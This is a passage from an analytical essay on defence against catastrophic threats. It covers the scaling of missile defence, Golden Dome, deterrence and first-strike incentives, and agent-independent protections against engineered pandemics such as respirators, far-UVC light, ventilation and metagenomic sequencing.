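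The cost-exchange ratio describes one further step in a competition between attacker and defender. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied the whole course of such a competition. They treated the attacker's expected success as a function of both sides' investments, and examined how it changed as those investments grew in the same proportion.

In several kinds of conflict, as both sides spend more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. Take an example from computer security. Suppose a program contains ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find some at random. An attack succeeds only through a flaw that the defender has missed. If each side finds one flaw, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because the defender has probably found a different one. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. But if each finds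 all ten, the attacker has none, because the defender has missed nothing. Similarly, an invader can get through gaps in a thinly defended border, but a large enough defending army leaves no gaps.

Missile defence probably does not follow this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Let *A* be the number of attacking missiles and *D* the number of interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor hits its target with probability *P*, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits is

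*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)<sup>*D*/*A*</sup>.

If both sides grow in proportion, *D*/*A* stays the same and the number of hits rises in proportion to *A*. Suppose that *P* is 80 per cent, every surviving missile hits, and there are two interceptors for each missile. An attack with 100 missiles then produces four hits, and one with 1,000 missiles produces 40, even though the defender also has ten times as many interceptors. To hold the number of hits at four, the defender would need 3,625 interceptors instead of 200, about 18 times as many for an attack ten times as large.

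The balance would favour the defender only if interceptors filled the sky so densely that no missile could get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because so many interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another. They think this is more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

The model describes a single exchange of missiles aimed at one ship, so it cannot predict the outcome of a nuclear war. It also leaves out money, and a defender could gain if interceptors became much cheaper than missiles. Still, it undermines the hope that a defence that lets some warheads through would become adequate if everybody spent enough, because if the same percentage gets through, a larger attack lands more warheads.

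### American missile defence in practice

The United States has worked on defences against ballistic missiles for more than 65 years and spent about 400 billion dollars on them. The American Physical Society concluded that nobody has yet shown that any of these systems is effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. It expected the capabilities of the existing systems to remain low for the next 15 years.

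The study considered a relatively easy case for the defence, an attack by North Korea with one missile or with ten fired in quick succession. It left out Russia and China, whose forces are larger and more sophisticated. It also left out manoeuvring warheads and missiles that carry several warheads, because North Korea had not yet demonstrated them at intercontinental range. The study covered the technical prospects of defence and did not address whether a limited defence might be worth having for other reasons.

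The only system in place to protect the continental United States from such missiles is the Ground-based Midcourse Defense. Its interceptors, based in Alaska and California, are designed to hit warheads in space, where decoys work best. When the physicists criticised the system's tests in a 2022 version of their study, the government's Missile Defense Agency pointed to recent successes, according to the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service. The two positions are compatible, because a successful test proves that an interceptor can hit a warhead, which was once in doubt, but not how often one would do so against an enemy who had prepared decoys in secret.

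#### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious system, now called Golden Dome, to protect against every kind of missile attack, from Russia and China as well as smaller states. It was to include interceptors in orbit. The first stage will be much narrower. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that this stage would aim to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders. It is due by 2028 and will rely largely on equipment the military already owns. A second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that is not yet ready.

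Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests the 2028 version could be little more than the existing system in Alaska with some additions, such as extra batteries around Washington. That would be a sensible start, but it would leave most American cities about as exposed to a Russian attack as they are now.

The cost depends on which system is meant. Guetlein estimates that his programme will cost about 185 billion dollars through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, estimated that a system fully meeting the president's order would cost 1.2 trillion dollars over 20 years. Guetlein objected that this figure did not reflect what his programme was building.

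Interceptors in orbit account for much of the difference. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome”...*, citing Bloomberg, says the budget office estimates they would cost more than 700 billion dollars, and that Guetlein will not go ahead with them without an acceptable price. He has also told senators that firing interceptors worth millions of dollars at cheaper weapons cannot work in the long run, in effect applying Nitze's criterion of cost-effectiveness at the margin.

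Congress may not fund even the smaller version. Giltner reports in *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* that Senate appropriators cut the 2027 request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion. Giltner opposes the project and wanted them to cut the rest as well.

### What conventional missile attacks can show

Supporters of missile defence can point to Israel, which, with help from allies, has shot down most of the ballistic missiles Iran has fired at it since April 2024. These attacks were more realistic than any test because the defenders did not choose the time or the targets, and many missiles arrived at once. They can show that interceptors hit real missiles under pressure, and also how quickly stocks run down and whether factories can replace them.

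An interception rate from one of these attacks can be misleading. It is higher if it leaves out missiles that the defenders let fall on open ground, and it may combine slow drones with fast ballistic missiles, which are much harder to stop. It also applies only to the tactics the attacker used. An attacker who fired larger salvos or had learned from the previous attack might get more weapons through.

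The same rate can't be assumed for an intercontinental nuclear attack. The American Physical Society calls the problems of stopping intercontinental missiles profoundly different from, and much greater than, those facing Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets. The warheads are faster and spend longer in space, where decoys can hide them.

Even if the interception rate did carry over, it would be less reassuring, because a country can survive hits from conventional missiles that would destroy it if they were nuclear. Lamb (2026), the physicist who chaired the American Physical Society's study, writes in *The Golden Dome Proposal* that even a limited nuclear attack on Israel would be catastrophic. An enemy could also hide a few nuclear missiles among many conventional ones, and the defenders might not know which to stop first.

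### The case for a partial shield

Those who favour a partial defence do not need to show that it would stop everything. If it had an even chance of stopping a single missile launched by accident at a large city, it would save half a million lives on average. The usual objections are also weak for an accidental launch, because there are few missiles and nobody is trying to saturate the defence.

A partial shield may also make small threats less useful. Without one, a government that fires a single reliable missile can expect it to arrive. If the defence stops 90 per cent of missiles, the government has to fire 22 to have a 90 per cent chance that at least one gets through. A state with ten missiles cannot do that, and a state with more would have to begin a much larger attack than it may have wanted. This is the best argument for the limited aims of Golden Dome's first stage, though it assumes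 that the defence really does stop 90 per cent and that the interceptors don't all fail together.

Supporters also want the United States to be less constrained in a crisis. Peters (2025), in *A Missile Defense Review for the United States*, presents the growing Chinese and Russian arsenals as a way to limit what the country can do. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Defending America*, argues that it has concentrated on defending its territory against long-range ballistic missiles and neglected cruise missiles, and that it urgently needs to defend against both. Wider coverage would answer part of Panofsky's objection about other ways of delivering a bomb, but it would cost more and would not stop a bomb on a ship in harbour.

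A defence can let a large share of warheads through and still succeed if it protects missiles rather than cities. A country with 1,000 missile silos only needs enough of them to survive that it can retaliate. President Nixon followed this logic when he used equipment intended for defending American cities to defend missile sites instead. The resulting system, Safeguard, operated at one site for less than a year before the government decided that its limited effectiveness did not justify the expense.

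A weak shield can therefore have value, but how much depends on the enemy's response, which an estimate of lives saved in a single attack leaves out. A shield built against ten missiles protects much less if the enemy responds by building 100.

### Deterrence

Brodie's answer to the lack of a defence was deterrence. He argued that an aggressor who faced retaliation would suffer far more destruction than any defeated nation in history, so no victory would be worth it. He wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from now on it had to be to prevent them.

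Even a few nuclear weapons cause terrible damage if they get through, which is why missile defence fails and deterrence succeeds. A retaliating country does not need to deliver many, and retaliation does not even have to be certain. Brodie thought that a good chance of it was enough, or just the belief that there was one. In that sense deterrence was the one response that matched the weapon's power, because it used that power to change the attacker's decision.

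Deterrence was harder to arrange than many people assumed. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) criticised the idea that a handful of bombs on each side would make war irrational, because a country can deter an attack only with weapons that would survive it. He considered ten bombers in very strong shelters, spread over ten bases, and estimated that each had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a large missile attack. Any surviving bombers would still need an order to retaliate, enough fuel to reach the enemy, and a way through its air defences. The enemy might also have evacuated or sheltered its people.

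The effects of these obstacles compound, as those of layers of defence do. If a weapon has an 80 per cent chance of overcoming each of five obstacles, only about a third of such weapons overcome all five. Large forces that are hard to find can make up for this, which is why missile submarines later made such a difference.

#### Whether the threat is believable

Retaliating after a nuclear attack cannot undo it and may provoke another. Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, observed that a country's threat to retaliate would hardly deter anyone if the country could be relied on to behave sensibly after an attack. He argued that the threat works because an attacker cannot count on people under nuclear attack to decide calmly. The protection therefore depends partly on the possibility that somebody will retaliate even though it is against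 their own country's interests.

Rothenberg also thought that deterrence discouraged major provocations but not minor ones, and might even encourage the latter. The historical record fits this reasonably well. Panofsky counted roughly 100 armed conflicts in the 55 years after the attacks on Japan, but no further use of nuclear weapons.

That record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because a long peace is compatible with a substantial annual risk. If the chance of a nuclear attack were 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be about 45 per cent. No one can be sure, either, how much of the peace was due to deterrence rather than diplomacy, moral revulsion or luck.

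#### What deterrence leaves exposed

Fear of retaliation may not prevent an accidental war, because nobody decides to start one. Precautions that make retaliation more certain can also make accidents more likely. Wohlstetter warned that keeping more armed bombers in the air would increase the danger of an accident, and that spreading out control of the weapons, so that an enemy could not destroy it in one attack, raised similar problems.

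Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish. Brodie dismissed the idea of an unidentified attacker as almost too preposterous to answer. He argued that an attack would follow obvious hostility, and that with only two or three great powers, the main rival would be clear. This was plausible in 1946 but is less so now that more countries have nuclear weapons, and it never covered a small group that might steal or buy a weapon and deliver it by ship.

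Brodie admitted that the threat of retaliation might not restrain "madmen rulers", but he hoped that it would restrain their military supporters. That would work only if the ruler needed other people's cooperation. A group that has no territory to lose, or wants to die, may have no members whom the threat would deter.

A missile shield does not fill most of these gaps in deterrence. It could help with an accidental launch of a few missiles. But an attacker who wants to stay anonymous would avoid missiles because their origin is easy to trace, and many groups that are hard to deter would avoid them too. Shields and deterrence both work best against missiles from a known state, so if one fails because the bomb arrived by ship, the other is likely to fail as well.

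### Why a shield may encourage a first strike

A missile defence too weak to stop a full attack may be strong enough to stop most of a damaged enemy's retaliation. For example, country A might have 100 interceptors, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, and country B might have 1,000 warheads. If B launches them all first, A stops about 90 and about 910 arrive. If A attacks first and destroys 90 per cent of B's warheads, B can retaliate with only 100, and about ten arrive.

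The same interceptors are almost useless to A if it waits to be attacked, but very useful if it strikes first. B cannot be sure that A has no intention of doing so. In a crisis, B may launch before it loses its weapons, and A, expecting this, has a further reason to strike first. The shield then makes the war it was meant to protect against more likely, and this can add more expected harm than the shield removes by reducing the damage from some attacks.

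B can restore its ability to retaliate by building more weapons. *One Step Back, Two Steps Forward* describes how rivals take a credible national shield as a sign that its owner wants to attack without being punished, so they build more missiles, which puts pressure on the owner to improve the shield. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to stop such a cycle by limiting their defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and in 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the attack that American defences should be able to meet.

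Analysts disagree about how far American defences have caused the present build-up. Russia and China have explored weapons that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit and can approach from an unexpected direction. Peters treats these weapons as a threat that calls for better defences. The American Physical Society lists them among the weapons that may get around American defences, and says that fear of a future American breakthrough gives Russia and China a reason to build more. Both views could be right. If the two countries would have built the weapons anyway, a shield does less harm than its critics think, but it would still have to stop those weapons.

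Rivals respond to a shield before it works. Missiles and submarines take years to build, so military planners have to prepare for the possibility that the other side's research will succeed. The American Physical Society points out that a shield therefore starts to harm relations between nuclear powers at once, although its protection becomes decisive only when it is nearly perfect.

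## Does the defence cover the variants? Protection against engineered pandemics

It is unusually important for a biological defence to work against many threats, because people preparing for an engineered pandemic don't know which pathogen they will face. The attacker chooses it and may have altered it, whereas engineers designing a missile shield know roughly how a warhead behaves. A vaccine can act directly on the harm and protect almost everyone who takes it, yet be useless if the attacker picks a different pathogen.

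A tailored defence works against one agent or a few close relatives, while an agent-independent defence works against almost any agent that spreads in a certain way. For example, a filter that catches small particles will catch an airborne pathogen whatever its genes are, because the pathogen has to travel through the air to enter somebody's lungs.

| Defence | How it reduces infection or illness | What its users must know about the agent |
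|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Prepares the immune system to recognise part of the pathogen | Which part to recognise |
| Drug | Blocks machinery that the pathogen needs in order to multiply | Which machinery to block |
| Respirator | Filters the air that one person breathes | That it is airborne |
| Ventilation and filtration | Replace or clean the air that people share | That it is airborne |
| Far-ultraviolet light | Damages pathogens in the air of an occupied room | That it is airborne and sensitive to the light |
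| Sequencing | Reveals unfamiliar genetic material that is spreading, so that people start other measures | That it has genetic material a sequencer can read |

### Why the attacker's choice matters

Suppose 20 agents could cause a catastrophe and a country has perfect vaccines against 19 of them. If the next outbreak is natural and each agent is equally likely to cause it, the vaccines have a 95 per cent chance of covering it. The chance is close to zero if the agent is chosen by an attacker who knows what is in the stockpile.

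*The four pillars*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two reasons against listing likely agents and preparing a remedy for each. The method suits natural diseases, but nobody can be sure that the list is complete, and a determined enemy can try to defeat the remedies. The Soviet weapons programme, for example, worked on making a known disease resist antibiotics.

The number of potential attackers may also be growing. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) warns that research and cheaper DNA synthesis could within years enable tens of thousands of people to create especially dangerous pathogens. Artificial intelligence may add to them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could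 not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

American preparations have mostly been tailored to specific agents. According to *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, the federal body responsible for medical countermeasures has spent most of its budget on a "one bug, one drug" approach, in which each product can take years and cost billions of dollars. Lerner and colleagues point out that broad defences also have the advantage of not revealing to an enemy which agents a government fears most.

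Broad defences are often weaker than specific ones, however. Lerner and colleagues cite a model of measles in schools that compared vaccinated pupils in ordinary classrooms with unvaccinated pupils in classrooms that had better filters, much more ventilation and portable air cleaners. In the model, the unvaccinated pupils still had 30 times the risk. When a good vaccine matches the pathogen, filters are a poor substitute for it.

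### How partial measures combine

No single measure has to stop an outbreak. The reproduction number is the average number of people whom each infected person infects, and an outbreak shrinks once this number falls below 1. Let *R*<sub>0</sub> be the reproduction number without any measures. Each measure has a coverage *c*, the share of people it protects, and an efficacy *e*, the share of transmission it prevents among them. If the measures work independently of each other, the new reproduction number is

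*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *c*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *c*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>) × (1 − *c*<sub>3</sub>*e*<sub>3</sub>) …

Suppose a disease has a reproduction number of 6, and three measures against it (a vaccine, respirators and cleaner indoor air) are each 60 per cent effective. At 70 per cent coverage, each measure multiplies the reproduction number by 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.58. Together they reduce it to 6 × 0.58<sup>3</sup>, about 1.17, so the outbreak still grows. At 80 per cent coverage, each measure multiplies it by 0.52, which reduces it to about 0.84, so the outbreak shrinks.

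That small difference in coverage has large effects over time. If 1,000 people are newly infected at the start, the tenth round of infection after that will produce about 4,800 new cases at 70 per cent coverage and about 180 at 80 per cent. Coverage must exceed 75 per cent for the number of new cases to fall from one round to the next.

If an attacker made a pathogen that escaped the vaccine entirely, the same formula gives a reproduction number of 1.62 with the other two measures at 80 per cent coverage, so the outbreak would still grow. Those two measures would need to cover nearly 99 per cent of people to bring the number below 1.

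It is optimistic to assume that people adopt each measure independently, because those who refuse one often refuse the others. If the same 80 per cent of people adopt all three measures and the remaining 20 per cent adopt none, the reproduction number is about 1.5 instead of 0.84. Even a perfect respirator worn by 80 per cent of people would leave the reproduction number at 1.2, because the other 20 per cent could still infect each other.

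### Vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines are the best recent evidence of what a tailored defence can do. Estimates of the deaths they averted range from about 2.5 million by late 2024 to nearly 20 million in the first year of vaccination alone, and even the lowest is a very large benefit from one technology. The estimates differ so much largely because modellers disagree about how many unvaccinated people the virus would have killed.

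In December 2020, British and American regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines that had results from large trials, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Some of the delay was administrative. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' public notice.

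Governments and researchers want to develop a vaccine within 100 days of detecting a new pandemic, a goal that CFG's *Reinforcing biosecurity* endorses. This would be a great improvement, but a fast outbreak could do most of its damage before then. Infections that doubled every three days would grow from one to more than eight billion in about 100 days. A real outbreak would slow down as it ran out of people to infect, but not early enough for a vaccine alone to be an adequate defence. CFG therefore wants respirators, far-ultraviolet light and similar measures to reduce transmission until a vaccine is ready.

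Researchers are also trying to make broader vaccines, such as one that covers all influenza viruses or many relatives of the virus that causes COVID-19. These vaccines are still experimental. A successful one would save the time needed to match a vaccine to each new strain and would narrow an attacker's options, but the attacker could still use a virus outside the family the vaccine targets.

### Respirators

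A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. A factor of 100 means that one particle in 100 gets through. *The four pillars* gives these approximate figures:

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 respirator | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Elastomeric half-mask (reusable rubber or silicone, with replaceable filters) | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–80 |
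| Powered respirator with a fan | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 |

The essay favours the elastomeric half-mask, which can last more than ten years in storage and six months in use before the filters need replacing. If two people each wear one that filters both inhaled and exhaled air, each mask cuts transmission between them by a factor of 100, and together they cut it by a factor of 10,000. *The four pillars* estimates that even someone with measles infects at most one other person about every four minutes in a typical workplace. A 10,000-fold reduction would extend that to about four weeks of continuous exposure. Future pathogens might spread more easily than measles, but the amount of aerosol a person can breathe out sets some limit.

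These calculations assume that people wear the masks properly and all the time. But in most randomised trials among health workers, N95 respirators did not clearly prevent more infections than surgical masks, although they filter much better. One likely reason is that participants took their respirators off for part of the day and caught infections then or at home. *The four pillars* argues that people would be far more careful if infection meant near-certain death. That is plausible, but no trial can test it, and people wouldn't have this reason to be careful at the start of an outbreak, before they know how deadly the disease is.

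A government would not need to equip everybody. The essay cites estimates that between 12 and 45 million people in the United States do work that has to continue outside the home, such as running power stations, water plants and hospitals. Respirators for 40 million of them at $50 each would cost $2 billion. The US government bought about 2.7 million respirators in 2023 and 2024.

*The four pillars* also proposes a cheaper version, which would provide 30 million respirators for less than $500 million by the end of 2027, with most critical workers able to get one within 24 hours. This implies a price below $17 each, less than most of the masks now cost, though the essay reports that some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for under $5. One reader asked whether the sum included a distribution system that could deliver them in a day during a nationwide emergency. Another suggested using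 the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces. Neither exchange settled the cost. If half of the workers received their respirators too late, coverage would fall to 50 per cent however good the masks were.

### Cleaning the air

Measures that clean shared air have an advantage over masks because they can run before anyone notices an outbreak, and most need no effort from the people in the room. Engineers compare them by air changes per hour. Ten air changes per hour means bringing in fresh air equal to ten times the room's volume each hour. A filter or lamp provides ten equivalent air changes per hour if it reduces the amount of live pathogen in the air by as much as that fresh air would.

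High-risk hospital rooms typically have 12 air changes an hour. Opening windows can provide more. Lerner and colleagues report that a study of eight hospitals found a median of 28 with doors and windows open. They also describe a tuberculosis outbreak at a university where raising ventilation to 14 or 15 air changes an hour was associated with a 97 per cent fall in infections among close contacts. But open windows are unpleasant in winter, and many modern offices have none that open.

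#### Far-ultraviolet light

Conventional germicidal lamps emit ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 254 nanometres, which can burn skin and eyes, so installers usually put them inside ducts or aim them across the room above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet lamps emit light at 222 nanometres, which penetrates living tissue much less, so they can shine on the whole room while people are in it.

Lerner and colleagues describe another group's experiment, which used far-ultraviolet lamps against airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber. The lamps achieved the equivalent of 35 air changes an hour at an intensity that met an older exposure limit, and 184 at a higher intensity that met the newer American limit for skin. In well-mixed air with no new bacteria being added, removing 90 per cent of the bacteria would take about 11 minutes at 12 air changes an hour, four minutes at 35, and 45 seconds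 at 184.

Nobody was in the chamber, and the bacteria did not come from a coughing patient, so this is evidence about cleaning the air, not about preventing infections. *Ceiling-mounted far-UVC fixtures reduce the surface bioburden in occupied clinical areas* reports fewer microbes on surfaces in two occupied hospital areas. That is closer to normal use, but it still does not measure how many people fell ill. A 2026 study of hospital rooms, *Efficacy of continuous UV-C222 exposure of Candida auris, methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, reports that a lack of data on real-world effectiveness has limited the technology's use. *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections* describes a trial designed to supply some of that data. The trial randomly assigns groups of 18 to 36 residents in two Canadian care homes to areas with real or placebo lamps and compares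 their infections.

The closest completed trial tested a different kind of ultraviolet equipment, which disinfects air as it passes through or near the appliance. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), divided each of four Australian care homes into two zones. The appliances ran in one zone for six weeks and stayed off in the other, and after a two-week break the zones swapped. Over seven cycles, residents had 3.81 infections per zone per cycle with the appliances on and 4.17 with them off. That is a 9 per cent reduction, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 23 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase.

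The researchers later added an analysis of the trend over the whole trial, which found a statistically significant 12.2 per cent reduction in weekly infections. In InSight+ (2026), the trial's investigators call the reduction considerable and extrapolate it to the roughly 250,000 Australians in long-term care. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because they chose it after the trial had run much longer than planned. The appliances were only in corridors, dining rooms and other shared areas, so residents could still infect each other in bedrooms. The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of infections, so its main result does not rule out a modest benefit.

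Portable air purifiers have been similarly disappointing. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports a British randomised trial with more than 1,100 residents, in which purifiers did not prevent respiratory infections. Research had found that such filters could remove up to 99 per cent of the COVID-19 virus from the air. According to CIDRAP's headline, they work only if people use them properly. The formula for the reproduction number explains how both findings can be true, because a filter that works very well in a laboratory has no effect in rooms where it is off or absent.

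These results matter for the earlier example, which assumed that cleaner air was 60 per cent effective. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, a summary of a funder's research, gives a range of 30 to 75 per cent for germicidal ultraviolet light of all kinds. With 80 per cent coverage, and the vaccine and respirators as before, an efficacy of 75 per cent would lower the reproduction number to 0.65. At 30 per cent it would be 1.23, and the outbreak would grow. The care-home trials give more reason to plan for the lower end of the range than the upper.

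#### Safety, cost and gaps in coverage

Experts have recently disagreed more about the effects of high doses of far-ultraviolet light over many years than about whether it damages skin. The American body that recommends workplace limits has raised its eight-hour limit from 23 millijoules per square centimetre to 160 for eyes and about 480 for skin. Mice prone to skin cancer showed no obvious abnormalities after 66 weeks at 400 millijoules a day, five days a week. But the only long-term human study that Lerner and colleagues found followed six eye doctors for a year, and they were exposed for less than seven hours a week on average, at doses below the old limit.

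In *Far-ultraviolet light causes direct DNA damage in human lung cells and tissues*, Valanciute, Ross and colleagues (2025) report that far-ultraviolet light shone directly onto cultured lung cells and pieces of windpipe from donated lungs broke DNA in both, at doses between 5 and 50 millijoules. Twelve hours after a dose of 25 millijoules, 36 per cent of the lung cells were alive, compared with 82 per cent of cells left in the dark. The researchers were investigating whether doctors could use the light inside the lungs to treat infections, and concluded that it was too toxic. A ceiling lamp would not light up the inside of the lungs, so the result does not show that such lamps are unsafe. But because the light harms living cells it reaches, the safety of the lamps depends on how little gets past the outer layers of the skin and eyes.

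The lamps also create ozone, which is harmful in itself and can react with other chemicals to form fine particles. Ventilation or carbon filters can deal with this at extra cost, but the lamps already cost 10,000 to 20,000 dollars a year to disinfect 1,000 square feet. Lerner and colleagues recommend conventional ultraviolet light in the upper part of rooms, along with portable air cleaners, until the open questions about far-ultraviolet light are better answered. Advocates of the technology agree in Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) that several critical questions must be answered before trusted institutions could endorse it.

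Far-ultraviolet light also protects less broadly than a filter. A 2026 review, *Determinants of Microbial Resistance to Far-UVC 222 nm in Healthcare Pathogens*, concludes that it works much better on some kinds of microbe than on others. An attacker might exploit that difference, which is a reason to use lamps and filters together.

### Detecting an unknown pathogen

Detection reduces transmission only indirectly, by showing people when to put on respirators and start work on a vaccine. An ordinary laboratory test looks for a known pathogen, whereas metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a nasal swab, and can reveal a new one. Sequencing is most valuable against a disease that spreads for a long time before it makes people seriously ill. HIV spread for decades before doctors noticed it in the 1980s, and *The four pillars* describes a hypothetical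 disease that is similar but spreads through the air.

The essay sets a target of recognising any new pathogen by the time 0.1 per cent of people have caught it. If infections doubled every three days, about half the population would be infected 27 days later, after nine doublings. The target is for a future system, for which the essay suggests a budget of under 100 million dollars a year. Existing programmes are closer to pilots, and what they can detect depends on how many people they sample, how much of the pathogen those people shed, and how deeply the laboratory sequences each sample.

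Sampling alone limits any such system. If 0.1 per cent of people are carrying a pathogen and a programme collects 1,000 random swabs, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one comes from a carrier. A 95 per cent chance takes about 3,000 swabs, and a programme that waited for several positive samples before raising an alarm would need more. The sequencer still has to pick out the pathogen's few fragments from everything else in the sample.

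Coverage is uneven between countries. In a comment on the essay, a scientist working in Nigeria wrote that many places have no central sewers to sample, and that although his laboratory owned a sequencer, the cost of supplies limited its use. Another reader suggested swabbing volunteers in busy public places, which is cheaper than sewage monitoring where sewers are scarce. A pathogen released in a city with neither sewage monitoring nor swabbing would have time to spread before anyone detected it elsewhere.

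Early warning can also let a country keep a disease out. According to a further comment, islands and other places that closed their borders to COVID-19 had fewer deaths from all causes than normal in 2020 and 2021, after adjusting for age. Closing a border works against any disease that travellers carry, but only if it happens before many infected people have arrived.

### The case that defence will fail

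The physician Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a much bleaker assessment. In his model, *E* is the number of people or groups able to end technical civilisation, and *P* is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is

(1 − *P*)<sup>*Ey*</sup>,

and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*EP*) years. He suggests that advances in biotechnology could quickly raise *E* to 10,000. If each of these people had a one in ten million chance per year of using the technology, there would be a 1 per cent chance of civilisation ending within ten years, and the median survival time would be about 700 years.

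*E* is a rough estimate, and *P* is a guess. To indicate how many people might one day have the skills, Sotos used the almost 180,000 people who had written five or more scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, while accepting that far fewer were engineering organisms. The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds completely, so defence is crucial in determining *E*, which counts only people whose attack would get past it.

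Sotos gives several reasons to doubt that *E* would soon fall to zero as people develop a defence against each new danger. There may be very many possible attacks, each of which needs its own defence. If there were a million, and each defence took a year to develop, civilisation could remain exposed for a million years. Some defences may be impossible in principle, because they would have to disable something that all living things need, such as cells' ability to change which genes they use as conditions change.

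Even if a defence exists, it may not be in place when it is needed. Unless people can be vaccinated in advance, somebody has to detect the attack, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture and deliver a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease spreads widely. Leaders also have to decide to use the defence in time, and an attacker can try to confuse or delay them. Sotos considers letting each person hold the remedy and decide when to take it, but thinks no government has ever trusted its people that much.

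### The case for the defender

*The four pillars* reaches a more hopeful conclusion from what all pathogens have in common. Each has to enter a human body to harm anyone, and one that causes a catastrophe has to spread widely, which gives people a chance to detect it. An attacker can change a pathogen's genes in countless ways and a good filter will still stop it.

Respirators are a strong answer to the claim that each attack needs its own defence, because a respirator that protects against one airborne disease also protects against the next. They also weaken the claim that defence may be impossible. Sotos mentions an argument, based on a theorem about computer viruses, that no medical treatment could stop every possible self-replicating invader. That argument concerns remedies that act inside the body, whereas a respirator keeps the pathogen outside, and its filter only has to catch particles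 of a certain size, without recognising what they are.

The essay also offers a hunch about drugs. Everything that reproduces must contain complicated machinery, and some simple molecule ought to be able to jam it. An attacker who wanted to harm the whole world would have to use something that reproduces, and defenders could mass-produce the molecule that jams it. Even if such a molecule always exists, people still have to find one that doesn't also jam the machinery of human cells, and that search makes drug development slow.

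Physical barriers do less to solve the problems of deployment and activation. Respirators in a warehouse protect nobody until an official decides to release them. Lamps and filters that already run every day avoid this problem, but few buildings have enough of them. Giving people respirators to keep at home would be a form of decentralised defence. Sotos thought governments would not trust people with such a defence, but respirators should require much less trust than powerful drugs because a mask is hard to misuse.

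Even imperfect barriers help in Sotos's model. If barriers prevented nine out of ten attacks from ending civilisation, the median survival time in his example would rise from about 700 years to about 7,000. Many people could still die in the attacks that civilisation survived.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be the hardest case for physical barriers. Many of the molecules of life, including proteins and DNA, come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and recommended that nobody try to create them. Their behaviour outside a laboratory is uncertain. In the worst case that *The four pillars* considers, they infect people, animals and plants, persist in soil and dust,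 and spread around the world within months.

Mirror bacteria are a good test of how broad a defence is, because earlier lists of dangerous agents would probably have left them out. Existing vaccines would be little help, and many antibiotics might not fit their mirror-image targets. A filter would still catch them, since their size and behaviour in air would not depend on whether their molecules were mirror images.

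But two of the reasons for optimism about respirators would no longer hold. If people inhaled the bacteria from dust instead of from each other, no infected person's mask would filter the air first, so a respirator with a protection factor of 100 would reduce exposure by a factor of 100 rather than 10,000. Bringing the reproduction number below 1 would not end the danger either, because that number measures only spread from person to person, and people would still catch the infection from the soil.

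People also have to take their respirators off to eat, drink and sleep. Someone who wore one with a protection factor of 10,000 but removed it in contaminated air for 15 minutes a day, about 1 per cent of the time, would inhale nearly all of their daily dose in those 15 minutes. Their overall protection factor would be about 95. A better respirator would make almost no difference, so they would need somewhere with clean air to take it off.

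*The four pillars* calls the creation of such places biohardening. Hospitals already do this for patients with weak immune systems, using filtered air and sterile surfaces, and David Vetter, a boy born without a working immune system, lived for 12 years in sterile enclosures. Doing this for whole populations is difficult. The essay suggests fitting ordinary homes with filters improvised from insulation and with fans that push filtered air in, so that contaminated air can't leak in through gaps. Another possibility is triethylene glycol, a vapour that kills many airborne microbes at low concentrations. Lerner and colleagues report that in tests in ventilated rooms, it was as effective as 8.6 to 16.5 air changes an hour.

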